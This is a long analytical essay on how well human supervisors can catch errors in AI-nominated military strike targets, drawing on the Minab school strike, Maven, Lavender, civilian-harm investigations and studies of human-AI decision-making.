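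A recent, sharp picture would have given almost any supervisor reason to stop. The targeting officials reportedly used imagery that was seven years old, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says it did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because seven-year-old imagery would be from early 2019, after the pitch and the painted walls had appeared. The imagery may have been older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or the signs may have been visible and nobody recognised them. A closer look might have saved the school in that last case, but it would not have helped if the picture was older.

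The platform used to develop targets apparently also displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources described the alerts to CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). KEYT, which carries CNN's reporting, says that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and approved the strikes. Common Dreams' account of the same reporting says that senior officials received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted".

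These alerts were evidence that the system's label for the building might be wrong, though they couldn't have shown that it was a school. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other targets carried the same alert. If nearly all of them did, the alert couldn't single out Minab, but it was a reason to recheck the whole list before the attack. Rechecking more than 1,000 first-day targets would have been a lot of work, but the United States was choosing when to start and could have allowed time for it.

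The Bloomberg investigation reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. They could have assumed that a nomination without a flag had passed a check. But a missing warning is reassuring only if the system would have given one when something was wrong. It is also unclear how their expectation fits with CNN's report that alerts existed. The alerts may have been in another part of the system, or only senior people may have seen them.

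Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. It could help supervisors a great deal, provided it compares the entry with new information, because checking the same old entry again won't reveal any inconsistency.

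Labels can also mislead in the other direction. A July letter from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to the school's inclusion on lists of "verified targets". If a supervisor saw "verified" beside the site, they would have had a reason to stop checking.

People working outside the software might have caught the mistake. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site, though officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether a review would have been enough. Commanders can also choose to have the intelligence behind a target vetted, which includes looking at new imagery. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it is unclear whether they did so here. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public maps, which would at least add information from outside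 the military database.

United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had broken its duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. That finding holds whether or not the last person to approve the strike could have seen the mistake. If that person had only an old picture and label, the failure lay with those who had newer information, or could have got it, and didn't provide it.

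### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them software that scores the risk from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that a glitch had miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the glitch to study what people do when a machine errs and nobody has warned them.

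Researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. When the displayed score was too low, the workers often noticed that something was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60 percent of the underestimated ones for investigation, against about 30 percent of the others. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. The county offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases they had sent, but in only 15 percent of the others they had sent.

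The software also marked its highest-risk cases as "mandatory" investigations, which a worker could decline only with a superior's approval. Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases with this label but only 57 percent of those labeled by mistake, so they were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, despite the extra effort.

This is good evidence that people can correct a machine in real work with serious consequences. But a supervisor of nominated targets sees only the cases the software has flagged, so the relevant errors are scores that were too high. The workers did much worse on these. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear pattern for overestimated scores outside the highest band, and even in the mandatory group, workers investigated more than half of the cases the glitch had put there.

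If a decision not to investigate counts as a doubt, the workers doubted 43 percent of the wrongly labelled cases and 34 percent of all labelled cases, a ratio of about 1.3. Comparing the wrongly labelled cases with only the correctly labelled ones would give a somewhat higher ratio, but probably still one well below the 4 in the invented example. With a ratio of 1.3 and one nomination in ten wrong, rejecting a nomination because of a doubt would be worthwhile only if a wrongful strike were about seven times as bad as a missed target. The workers had other reasons to decline a case, such as a recent investigation of the same family, so the ratio is only a rough measure of their judgment.

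An "error" in this study also means that the displayed score differed from the one the software should have shown. The correct score could still be wrong about the child. The workers were catching faulty inputs, which is more like noticing an outdated database entry than noticing that a sound program has misjudged a clear picture.

The call screeners could catch a faulty score because they had information it did not reflect. They heard the call itself, which the score left out, and they could open the county's records to see a family's true history where the glitch had given the software a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access probably mattered a lot, along with having time to read the records and having learned the job before the software arrived. Their data can't separate these influences.

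If a person and a program use exactly the same facts, they can disagree only because they weigh those facts differently. A well-built program usually weighs them more consistently, so the person's doubt will often be the mistake. But if the person has heard a caller describe an injury that appears in no record, the disagreement can come from a fact the program didn't have. A supervisor who has only the label and the score can add only a different opinion.

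### Confidence scores and explanations

Designers can also try to make the machine's output more informative, for example by displaying a confidence score for each nomination. Suppose that 80 of 100 nominations have a score of 95 percent and 20 have a score of 70 percent, and that engineers have checked that the scores are accurate. There will be 4 errors in the first group and 6 in the second, so a fifth of the list contains more than half of the mistakes.

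A supervisor could use this to decide where to spend time. Rejecting all 20 weaker nominations would prevent 6 wrongful strikes but lose 14 real targets. That is about 2.3 targets lost for each wrongful strike prevented, nearly the same ratio as for the doubt in the earlier example. But a score cut-off could do that without a supervisor. The supervisor adds something only by telling the 6 wrong nominations from the 14 real targets, and the score can't help with that because it is the same for all 20.

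Scores can also fail just when a supervisor needs them. A program trained on few snowy pictures may give a high score to a wrong identification in one. Nothing would have lowered a score based on the Minab entry unless the software took account of the entry's age.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Participants used census data and a program's prediction to guess whether a person had a high income. Those who also saw the program's confidence score sensibly relied on the prediction more when the score was high, but their final answers weren't significantly more accurate. A low score doesn't tell a person what the right answer is.

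Another method is to explain the nomination, for example by listing the features that contributed most to it. An explanation could expose a bad reason, such as a launcher label that is based on a crane's shadow. But it can also make a wrong nomination more convincing. Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

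Showing people the situation may work better than explaining the software. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared the two approaches with 180 participants who worked with an imperfect program on a trajectory-planning task. One group saw contextual information about the task, drawn from what the program used, another saw a one-sentence explanation of the program's choice, a third saw both, and a baseline group saw neither.

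Context and explanations led to equal agreement on the final decisions, but people who saw the context were less inclined to over-rely on the program and better at identifying the conditions in which it erred. A supervisor needs to be able to identify those conditions to judge the machine. The result also qualifies the lesson from the child-welfare study, because the context came from the program's own inputs. People can apparently learn something useful from information the machine already has, if they see the information itself and not just a conclusion drawn from it.

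The participants were online recruits, not trained analysts, and none was choosing targets. Srivastava and Feigh also took the data for the baseline and context-only groups from their earlier experiments, so differences between the groups could partly reflect who took part and when. Both methods made people more confident in their own decisions, which is especially worrying for explanations if they don't help people find the errors.

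The Minab case shows the difference between explanation and context. An explanation of that nomination might have said that the site was a Revolutionary Guard facility less than 100 yards from a naval base. That would have been faithful to the data and made the strike look better founded. The context would have included the date of the last picture and the analyst's 2019 remark, if anyone had connected the two systems.

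## Whether supervisors learn which nominations were wrong

After a strike on a house, analysts can usually tell within hours whether it is still standing. Finding out whether a militant lived there can take months, and often nobody tries. A supervisor who learns only whether the house was destroyed won't get better at recognising wrong nominations, however many strikes they approve.

### What battle damage assessment measures

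Under American doctrine, battle damage assessment has three steps. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, often from video or images of the site. They then judge whether the target can still do its job, since trucks may be able to cross a bridge with a hole in it. Finally, they estimate the effect on the larger system, such as the enemy's supply network. Other specialists assess whether the weapon worked as intended. These assessments help a commander decide whether to strike again.

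Analysts can complete these steps without asking whether the target was the right one. Suppose the software labels a bakery as a weapons workshop and a supervisor approves the strike. The analysts can correctly report that the bomb landed where the crew aimed it, the roof fell in, and the building is out of action. A more accurate weapon makes such a favorable report more likely, even though the target was wrong.

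In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two houses in Mosul and posted the video on YouTube, describing it as the destruction of a car-bomb facility. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother. Razzo survived, but the bombs killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Whoever approved the target could have watched the video many times without seeing any sign of the mistake.

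With enough work, an army can check who died in a strike. The Israeli officers who described Lavender to +972 Magazine said that in earlier operations, intelligence staff did this by, for example, listening to relatives' phone calls. They said the army kept this step for senior commanders but dropped it for the junior suspects Lavender marked, to save time. For the junior suspects, one source said, the air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the staff moved on to the next target. The staff often didn't know whether the suspect had been at home.

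This testimony has the same weaknesses as the 20-second figure. The priority the officers described makes military sense, because a senior commander who survives is worth a second strike. But most of the people on Lavender's list were junior, so if the officers are right, the army stopped checking the group it had relied on the software most to find.

### What reporters found at strike sites

*The Uncounted* (2017), which told Razzo's story, also reported on the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites, interviewed survivors and witnesses, looked for signs of what had been there, and gave the coalition the coordinates to establish which strikes were its own. They found that one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate of about one in 157 implied by the coalition's own count.

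Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians, which would be roughly one coalition strike in ten. The figure is uncertain, because fighters may have left before the strike and residents may not have known about them. The areas they surveyed also probably didn't represent the whole campaign, which included strikes on open country. Even so, these problems can hardly explain a 31-fold difference. Nearly all of these strikes came before Maven reached Iraq, so armies were failing to find their mistakes well before software nominated targets.

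Khan later obtained the Pentagon's assessments of 1,311 reports of civilian harm from the same air war, and The New York Times published her review of them in 2021. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Its investigators had almost never visited a site or interviewed a survivor, and relied heavily on the military's video and strike logs. According to the military's assessments, misidentification played a part in 4 percent of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of strikes and accounted for almost a third of the dead and injured.

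These sites weren't a random sample either, but there is good reason to think the military's figure is too low. If analysts mistook a family for fighters in a video, another analyst watching the same video may well repeat the mistake, which a neighbour could quickly correct.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, reviewed the whole process in 2022 at the request of Congress. It found that the Pentagon was not adequately organised, trained or equipped to deal with civilian harm. Intelligence staff concentrated on the enemy, which left few resources for learning about civilians. Knowing who normally lives in a house would help an analyst before a strike and an investigator after it.

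Even a thorough investigation of civilian harm may not show a supervisor whether the nomination was correct. If a strike on a real commander kills the family next door, investigators will confirm civilian deaths even though the software identified its target correctly. Wrong nominations recorded as successes are harder to notice. The Intercept (2019) reported that a military document and a former commander's remarks suggested that Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, may have been counting all men of military age killed in its strikes as combatants. An army that does this will record a strike as a success even when the software mistook a civilian man for a militant.

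### Who hears about a mistake, and when

Relatives, local reporters or a monitoring group are usually the first to report a mistake. The claim may then reach a military command, whose staff decide whether it is credible and report to senior officers. The supervisor who approved the nomination has no obvious role in this process, and it is unclear whether any armed force routinely sends the finding back to that person.

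News of a mistake can also come very late. An American strike near El Burr in Somalia killed civilians, including a child, on 1 April 2018. Africa Command admitted this in April 2019 after a year of denials, according to *Civilian Casualties* (2018) by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. After a year, a supervisor may have changed jobs. One still in the same job would have to remember what was on the screen for one strike among hundreds, and so would learn very little from the finding unless somebody had kept a copy of the screen with it.

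Supervisors also need a way to connect a death with a nomination. In February 2024 the United States carried out 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official later said that Maven had helped to choose targets. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, one missile killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, beside a car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Months later the military acknowledged that the strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. It then said it couldn't tell whether AI had played a part in that strike. Al-Rawi may have been a bystander, so his death doesn't show that the target was wrong. But if the military can't say which targets the software nominated, it can't tell a supervisor or an engineer how good the nominations were.

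Sometimes the military and the survivors never agree on what happened. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an attack during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in helicopters. Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle. If there was a mistake, it was in treating the people inside as hostile, and supervisors could not find that mistake in a record that showed only that a vehicle was detected and destroyed.

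The problem extends to Britain. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more autonomous targeting.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection offices

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm, and it later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the department's inspector general found the Pentagon had made progress until 2025. Then senior officials proposed to eliminate or greatly reduce much of the program. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Meetings stopped and staff left or moved to other work, although nobody had formally decided the program's future.

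The center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. Across the department, staff working on civilian harm fell from about 200 to fewer than 40, according to a Politico report relayed by the Czech site natoaktual.cz. The center's remaining staff said they weren't allowed to investigate the Minab strike, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. When Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which was attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, the command replied that it had no infrastructure for handling such reports.

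The worst loss for a supervisor may be a database meant to track incidents of civilian harm, which the Pentagon stopped funding. Without it, an analyst can't easily look for patterns across many mistakes. On the day the inspector general's findings came out in May 2026, the top commander of the war in Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the database could have been used to do that.

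The Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing harm. The department has said it is moving this work into the combat commands. That could improve feedback, since an investigator in the same building as the supervisor is more likely to talk to them than one in Washington. But Central Command, which was fighting the largest war, had only one person left doing this work.

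The Pentagon has also been developing an AI assistant to speed up the center's work, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), and a defense official told reporters that Maven offered a "better layer of protection". Software could match reports of harm with strike logs faster than nine people can, but someone would still have to find out who was in the building that was struck.

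*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, by ProPublica, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled the top commanders in early 2025 and that all of them opposed abolishing the program. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The program may now return in part. The Pentagon still admits some mistakes. Its 2025 report on civilian casualties confirmed that the air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 had killed 153 civilians, most of them in two strikes. But incidents that large are much easier to find than small ones, which supervisors also need to hear about.

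### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Outsiders can't see which nominations were wrong, so they have tried to compare civilian deaths before and after an army introduced the software. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by Airwars, does this for Somalia, where the Pentagon installed Maven at an airbase in December 2017. It uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the results. The last row of the table divides deaths by strikes.

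| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for about 19. Maven could be partly responsible for the increase in strikes, because the Pentagon bought it to find more targets faster.

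The higher toll per strike is better evidence that targeting got worse, but it is still weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only nine, and the difference between nine in 64 and a little over 30 in 153 could easily be chance. The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that civilians would be safe, as The Intercept (2020) explained. Officers lower down the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers both strict and loose rules.

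Airwars' records are broad because they draw on Somali and American news, military statements, other organisations' research, freedom-of-information requests and social media. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), a study that used them, counted 329 likely strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda, of which Africa Command had claimed 245. A Hiiraan Online analysis of 2023 figures warned that Airwars may be attributing other forces' strikes to the United States.

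Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in the incidents it considers reasonably well supported, but Shabibi's figures for just four years add up to 104. He may have included weaker allegations, or Airwars may have revised its records since. Either way, the 79 deaths shouldn't all be treated as confirmed.

But the American figure is even harder to believe. Airwars lists five civilian deaths that the United States has confirmed for the whole campaign. In 2018 Africa Command tracked 14 allegations and found two of them credible. More recently it examined its November 2025 strikes around the town of Jamaame and said the evidence didn't meet its standard for concluding that they had killed civilians, which is "more likely than not". UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* notes that the command didn't say whether it had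 interviewed any witnesses. The Guardian interviewed witnesses, studied photographs, videos and X-rays of the wounded, and concluded that the attack had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*.

Africa Command left open the possibility of new evidence, and failing to establish that civilians died is different from establishing that none did. A supervisor would probably take either finding to mean there was no mistake. The number of strikes is also growing. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counted at least 207 in Trump's second term by July, compared with 48 under President Biden, and says Africa Command's statements after strikes have become less complete.

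Shabibi concluded that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That fairly answers people who claim it did, but his data can't show that it increased harm either. The Pentagon could answer the question much better than he can by comparing strikes that began with a nomination to strikes that didn't, if it recorded which were which. Katrina Manson's book on Maven suggests why nobody hurried to make that comparison in Somalia, where, she writes, the operational risks of "messing up weren't as high".

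### Air defence and strikes on vehicles

Some military work, such as air defence, gives people much better feedback. If a crew ignores a real missile, the missile explodes a few minutes later. If the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, the aircraft's base soon notices that it is missing. An army can reasonably say that these crews have a chance to learn from their mistakes.

Most crews get little practice because they rarely fire at anything real. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 about ten days later. Everyone knew about the first mistake by then, so one prompt, unmistakable result was evidently not enough to prevent the second.

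Strikes on military vehicles can also give good feedback. The crew of a small attack drone often watches video until impact, and a second drone may film what happens next. If the target was a tank, its turret and tracks are visible, and exploding ammunition is further confirmation. Crews can also discover what the software missed. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. He could only know that if people had found the others another way.

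The same video can be misleading when the target is a civilian type of vehicle. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew followed a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours and then destroyed it. Central Command pointed to secondary explosions as a sign that the car had contained explosives. Less than three weeks later, after reporters had investigated, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Its reviewers thought a propane tank might have caused the second blast. The crew had watched the car continuously and in good light, and the video after the strike seemed to confirm their mistaken judgment.

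### How selective feedback keeps people confident

A supervisor can approve or reject a nomination, and the nomination can be right or wrong. Supervisors in air defence get feedback on all four combinations, but feedback on strikes against supposed militants at home is very uneven.

| | Nomination was right | Nomination was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves | The target is gone, which looks like success | The target is gone, which looks like success unless someone checks identity |
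| Supervisor rejects | Usually silence, but occasionally the man carries out an attack | Silence |

A supervisor who correctly rejects the nomination of a shopkeeper never gets credit for it, because nothing happens afterwards. Supervisors hear about a rejection only when it let a real militant escape, while nearly every approval looks like a success. A conscientious supervisor who tried to learn from this feedback would gradually approve more nominations, even if the software was getting worse.

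*Confidence in Judgment* (1978), by Hogarth and fellow psychologist Hillel Einhorn, explains how people stay confident under these conditions. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out, but not how the people they rejected would have done. The share of hires who succeed depends partly on the employer's judgment and partly on how many of the applicants were good. If most were good, even an employer who picks at random will see mostly successes. Einhorn and Hogarth argued that people tend to remember how often they were right and give much less thought to how often they would have been right by picking at random.

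The effect is strong when nine nominations in ten are correct. A supervisor who approves all of them is right 90 percent of the time. Suppose a skilled supervisor rejects half of the wrong nominations and only 5 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, this supervisor approves 855 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so 94.5 percent of the approvals are correct. The skilled supervisor prevents 50 wrongful strikes, but the two supervisors would have almost the same experience of the job. Telling their success rates apart with reasonable certainty would take about 300 strikes in which somebody had established who the target was.

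Einhorn and Hogarth also described how decisions can change the outcomes that people then treat as evidence. The typhoid physician did this by infecting his patients. Counting every dead man as a combatant changes only the recorded outcome, but the person who made the prediction still sees it confirmed.

In one study, statisticians had to say which cases they would need to see to check a consultant's claim that the market always rises when he predicts a rise. Most failed to pick the right ones. Looking at what he had predicted when the market fell is just as useful as looking at what happened when he predicted a rise. For nominations, the equivalent is to start from people known to have been civilians and check whether the software had marked them. Relatives and monitoring groups already supply many such names. A command that rejected these names would lose some of its most useful evidence.

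### Blaming the wrong adviser

A supervisor who learns that something went wrong still has to find the cause. The fault could lie in the image recognition, an old database entry, an analyst's label or the supervisor's own check. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a simple version of this problem with a naval computer game.

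Each player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many to send against the enemy's. Players made one decision a minute and had 30 seconds to make it. A game lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score appeared at the end. Parakh and Feigh recruited 30 people who played video games, and analysed six games each from 26 of them.

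Neither adviser was ideal, but the timing of the defence affected the score much more than the timing of the attack. The defence adviser tended to send aircraft immediately and in a batch, while players did better if they sent them late and gradually. After a bad game, players often left their defence as it was and delayed their attack. They did this much less after a good game, a statistically significant difference. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the attack adviser for losses that mostly came from the defence.

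That interpretation is plausible, but the study didn't measure blame directly. A player who held aircraft back after a defeat may have wanted a reserve without blaming either adviser. The difficulty also varied from game to game, and the advisers were poorly trained in the easy games, so some changes could have been reactions to a new situation. Nobody played a version with immediate results, so the experiment can't show that delay caused the problem. A running score was also visible throughout, so the feedback was less delayed than the title suggests.

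If anything, the supervisor is in a harder position than the players, who got a result within seven minutes and could soon try again. A supervisor who hears a year later that a strike killed a family might start to distrust the image-recognition program when the fault was an old address. They would then reject good nominations and keep approving bad ones.

### How many mistakes one supervisor would see

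The losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software makes 1,000 nominations and 10 percent are wrong. The supervisor approves 95 percent of the wrong ones. Somebody later checks the target's identity in 5 percent of strikes, and a fifth of those findings reach the supervisor.

| Stage | Wrong nominations left |
|---|---|
| The software makes 1,000 nominations | 100 |
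| The supervisor approves | 95 |
| Someone checks identity after the strike | 4.75 |
| The finding reaches the supervisor | 0.95 |

The supervisor therefore hears of about one confirmed mistake. If they approve correct nominations at the same rate, they also hear of eight or nine confirmed successes. For the other 940 or so strikes, they learn at most that there was an explosion.

Nobody can learn to recognise a kind of mistake from one example. Thirty might be enough to start noticing a pattern, though the number is arbitrary and the mistakes could all have different causes. At this rate, seeing thirty would take more than 31,000 nominations. At 20 seconds each, that is about 175 hours of work, which one person could in theory finish in a month. But armies divide the work. On these assumptions, if fifty people had shared Lavender's 37,000 names equally, each would have heard of less than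 one mistake on average.

The easiest improvement is to pass on what investigators already know. If every finding reached the supervisor, they would learn of thirty mistakes after about 6,300 nominations. If the army also checked identity in 20 percent of strikes, it would take about 1,600. The army should choose those strikes at random, because checking only the ones that produce complaints would miss people whose relatives are dead or have no way to complain. It could also send a sample of rejected nominations for a full review, which would give supervisors some feedback on the half of their decisions that normally get none.

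However, the supervisor would learn this way only after approving a very large number of wrongful strikes. Under the original assumptions, the supervisor would approve about 3,000 before hearing of thirty. Even with the better checks, the number would be about 150.

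## Whether practice can teach a supervisor where a machine fails

Supervisors seldom learn during a war which nominations were wrong, but an army could train them in exercises where somebody already knows the answers. If each practice nomination took a minute, including the time to show the answer, a supervisor could work through 300 in five hours. If one in ten were wrong, the supervisor would see 30 mistakes.

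This is a good reply to the worry about feedback, and it is probably right for some targets. How much supervisors would learn depends on where the answers come from and whether the software's mistakes follow a pattern people can recognize.

### Training with inserted errors

The simplest exercise uses old nominations. Staff collect cases in which investigators later established what the target was, and show a supervisor what was on the screen at the time. The supervisor approves or rejects each nomination at the usual pace and then immediately sees what the investigators found.

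An army could also insert false nominations into a supervisor's real work. The supervisor would learn which ones were tests only after deciding. The software would have to stop an approved fake before it reached anyone who could act on it, since a failure could lead to a missile strike on a place nobody had suspected.

Inserting errors into the list reveals habits that an exercise may miss, because people look more carefully when they know they are being tested. A supervisor who approves everything would catch none of the fakes, and one who rejects a tenth of the list at random would catch about a tenth of them. An army could find out fairly quickly this way which supervisors were checking the targets, without asking them how they think.

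Each supervisor's record needs the number of hits (wrong nominations the supervisor rejects) and the number of false alarms (correct nominations the supervisor rejects). Suppose two supervisors each review 300 practice nominations, 30 of which are wrong.

| | Hits, of 30 | False alarms, of 270 | Real targets lost per wrongful strike prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 24 | 135 | 5.6 |
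| Second supervisor | 18 | 27 | 1.5 |

The first supervisor catches more mistakes by rejecting more nominations, including half of the real targets. Compared with the second, they prevent 6 more wrongful strikes but reject 108 more real targets, so their approach is better only if a wrongful strike is more than 18 times as bad as a missed target. An army that recorded only the mistakes supervisors caught would reward the first supervisor without considering whether it agreed with that ratio.

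Thirty wrong nominations are also too few to grade a supervisor precisely. One who catches 18 of them has a hit rate of 60 percent, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. The share of wrong nominations in the exercise should be close to the share in real work, because supervisors who practise on a list that is half wrong may learn to reject far too many nominations.

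### Airport screeners, naval crews and Marines

Since the 1990s, airports have used software that adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to some X-ray images of passengers' bags during real screening. A message then tells the screener that the threat was artificial or that they missed it. This gives screeners practice at finding things they might otherwise never see in their careers. It may also keep them looking, since the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others have found in laboratory searches that people miss a larger share of rare objects than of common ones.

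A screener's score shows how well they find the pictures in the software's library. It is weaker evidence of how well they would find a real bomb, particularly one disguised as something else. Screeners could also learn to recognise the inserted pictures, for example by an unnatural edge. A supervisor could likewise learn to spot fake nominations if the fakes always lacked some detail that real files contain.

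After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme to improve its crews' decisions. Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) ran through much of the 1990s and worked on both training and displays. In a simulator, the instructors know what every aircraft is because they wrote the scenario. They can have an airliner fly towards the ship and afterwards show the crew when its altitude should have reassured them. But performance in a simulator is only indirect evidence of performance in combat, and ships are attacked too rarely to compare the two easily. The work on displays was at least as important, because the Vincennes crew had to compare altitude figures from memory.

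Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a way to train people for situations with no single right answer. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop they rank a few options and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and work out what they missed. The experts don't have to be present. In Hintze's own test, 14 recently promoted fire officers who saw the experts' answers scored 86.9 on the last of four scenarios, while 15 who didn't see them scored 73.6.

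Klein and others adapted this method for the military under the name ShadowBox. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) describes two trials of training in how to deal with civilians without antagonising them. In the first, about 60 Marines spent three hours on four scenarios. Those who saw the experts' answers agreed with the experts' first choice 46 percent of the time in the first scenario and 59 percent in the last. The Marines who got no feedback ended at 44 percent. In the second trial, 30 new Army officers trained on tablets for an average of 47 minutes. Their agreement with the experts rose from 48 to 58 percent, but there was no comparison group.

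Klein and Borders report these as improvements of 28 and 21 percent, which sound larger than rises of 13 and 10 percentage points. That is still a respectable gain for a few hours' work with no teacher. But 8 of the 29 Marines who saw the experts' answers agreed with them less at the end than at the start. Klein and Borders say they don't know how the scores translate to performance on the job. Klein had helped to develop the method, and Borders worked for the company named after it, so an independent trial would be welcome.

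The scores also depend on who counts as an expert. Klein and Borders began with eight experienced people for the military panel and dropped five because their answers didn't reflect the trust-building approach that the researchers wanted to teach. This was reasonable for a course with a definite aim, but it would be risky for identifying targets. If the analysts on a panel all believed that a man who changes phones often is a militant, trainees would learn that belief and their scores would go up. An army should score supervisors against what a target really was whenever it can establish that.

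The experts' reasons would still be useful, because a supervisor who learns only that an answer was wrong has to guess which sign they missed. Klein and Borders describe a video version in which trainees click on whatever seems important and then compare the time and place of their clicks with the experts'. This format would suit drone footage.

### Learning a program's error boundary

A supervisor can also practise judging the software. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) study a program's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. A user's mental model of the program is a guess at this boundary, based on the features the user can see. If a program failed only on vehicles in snow, a supervisor who knew this could trust it in all other cases.

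Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn such boundaries with an online game. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a program called Marvin. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't get better at judging the objects and could only learn when to trust Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting its advice when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. A player who didn't trust Marvin could press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

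Players did learn where Marvin failed. In one game it failed on small circles. The player lost money on a small red circle and started to overrule Marvin on those, but then lost money on small blue ones. After several more mistakes the player realised that the colour didn't matter, and made few errors from about the 45th round on.

Players found it harder to learn a boundary that took two separate rules to describe, and they generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. The biggest obstacle was inconsistency in Marvin's failures. Players still improved with practice when Marvin failed on 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others. But when it failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 percent of those that didn't, the share of players making the best choice stayed near half.

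Some of this may have been caution. When Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary, accepting its advice on the safer objects earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it made no errors on those objects. So a player who never trusted Marvin gave up very little. Players may therefore have understood the boundary somewhat better than their choices suggest.

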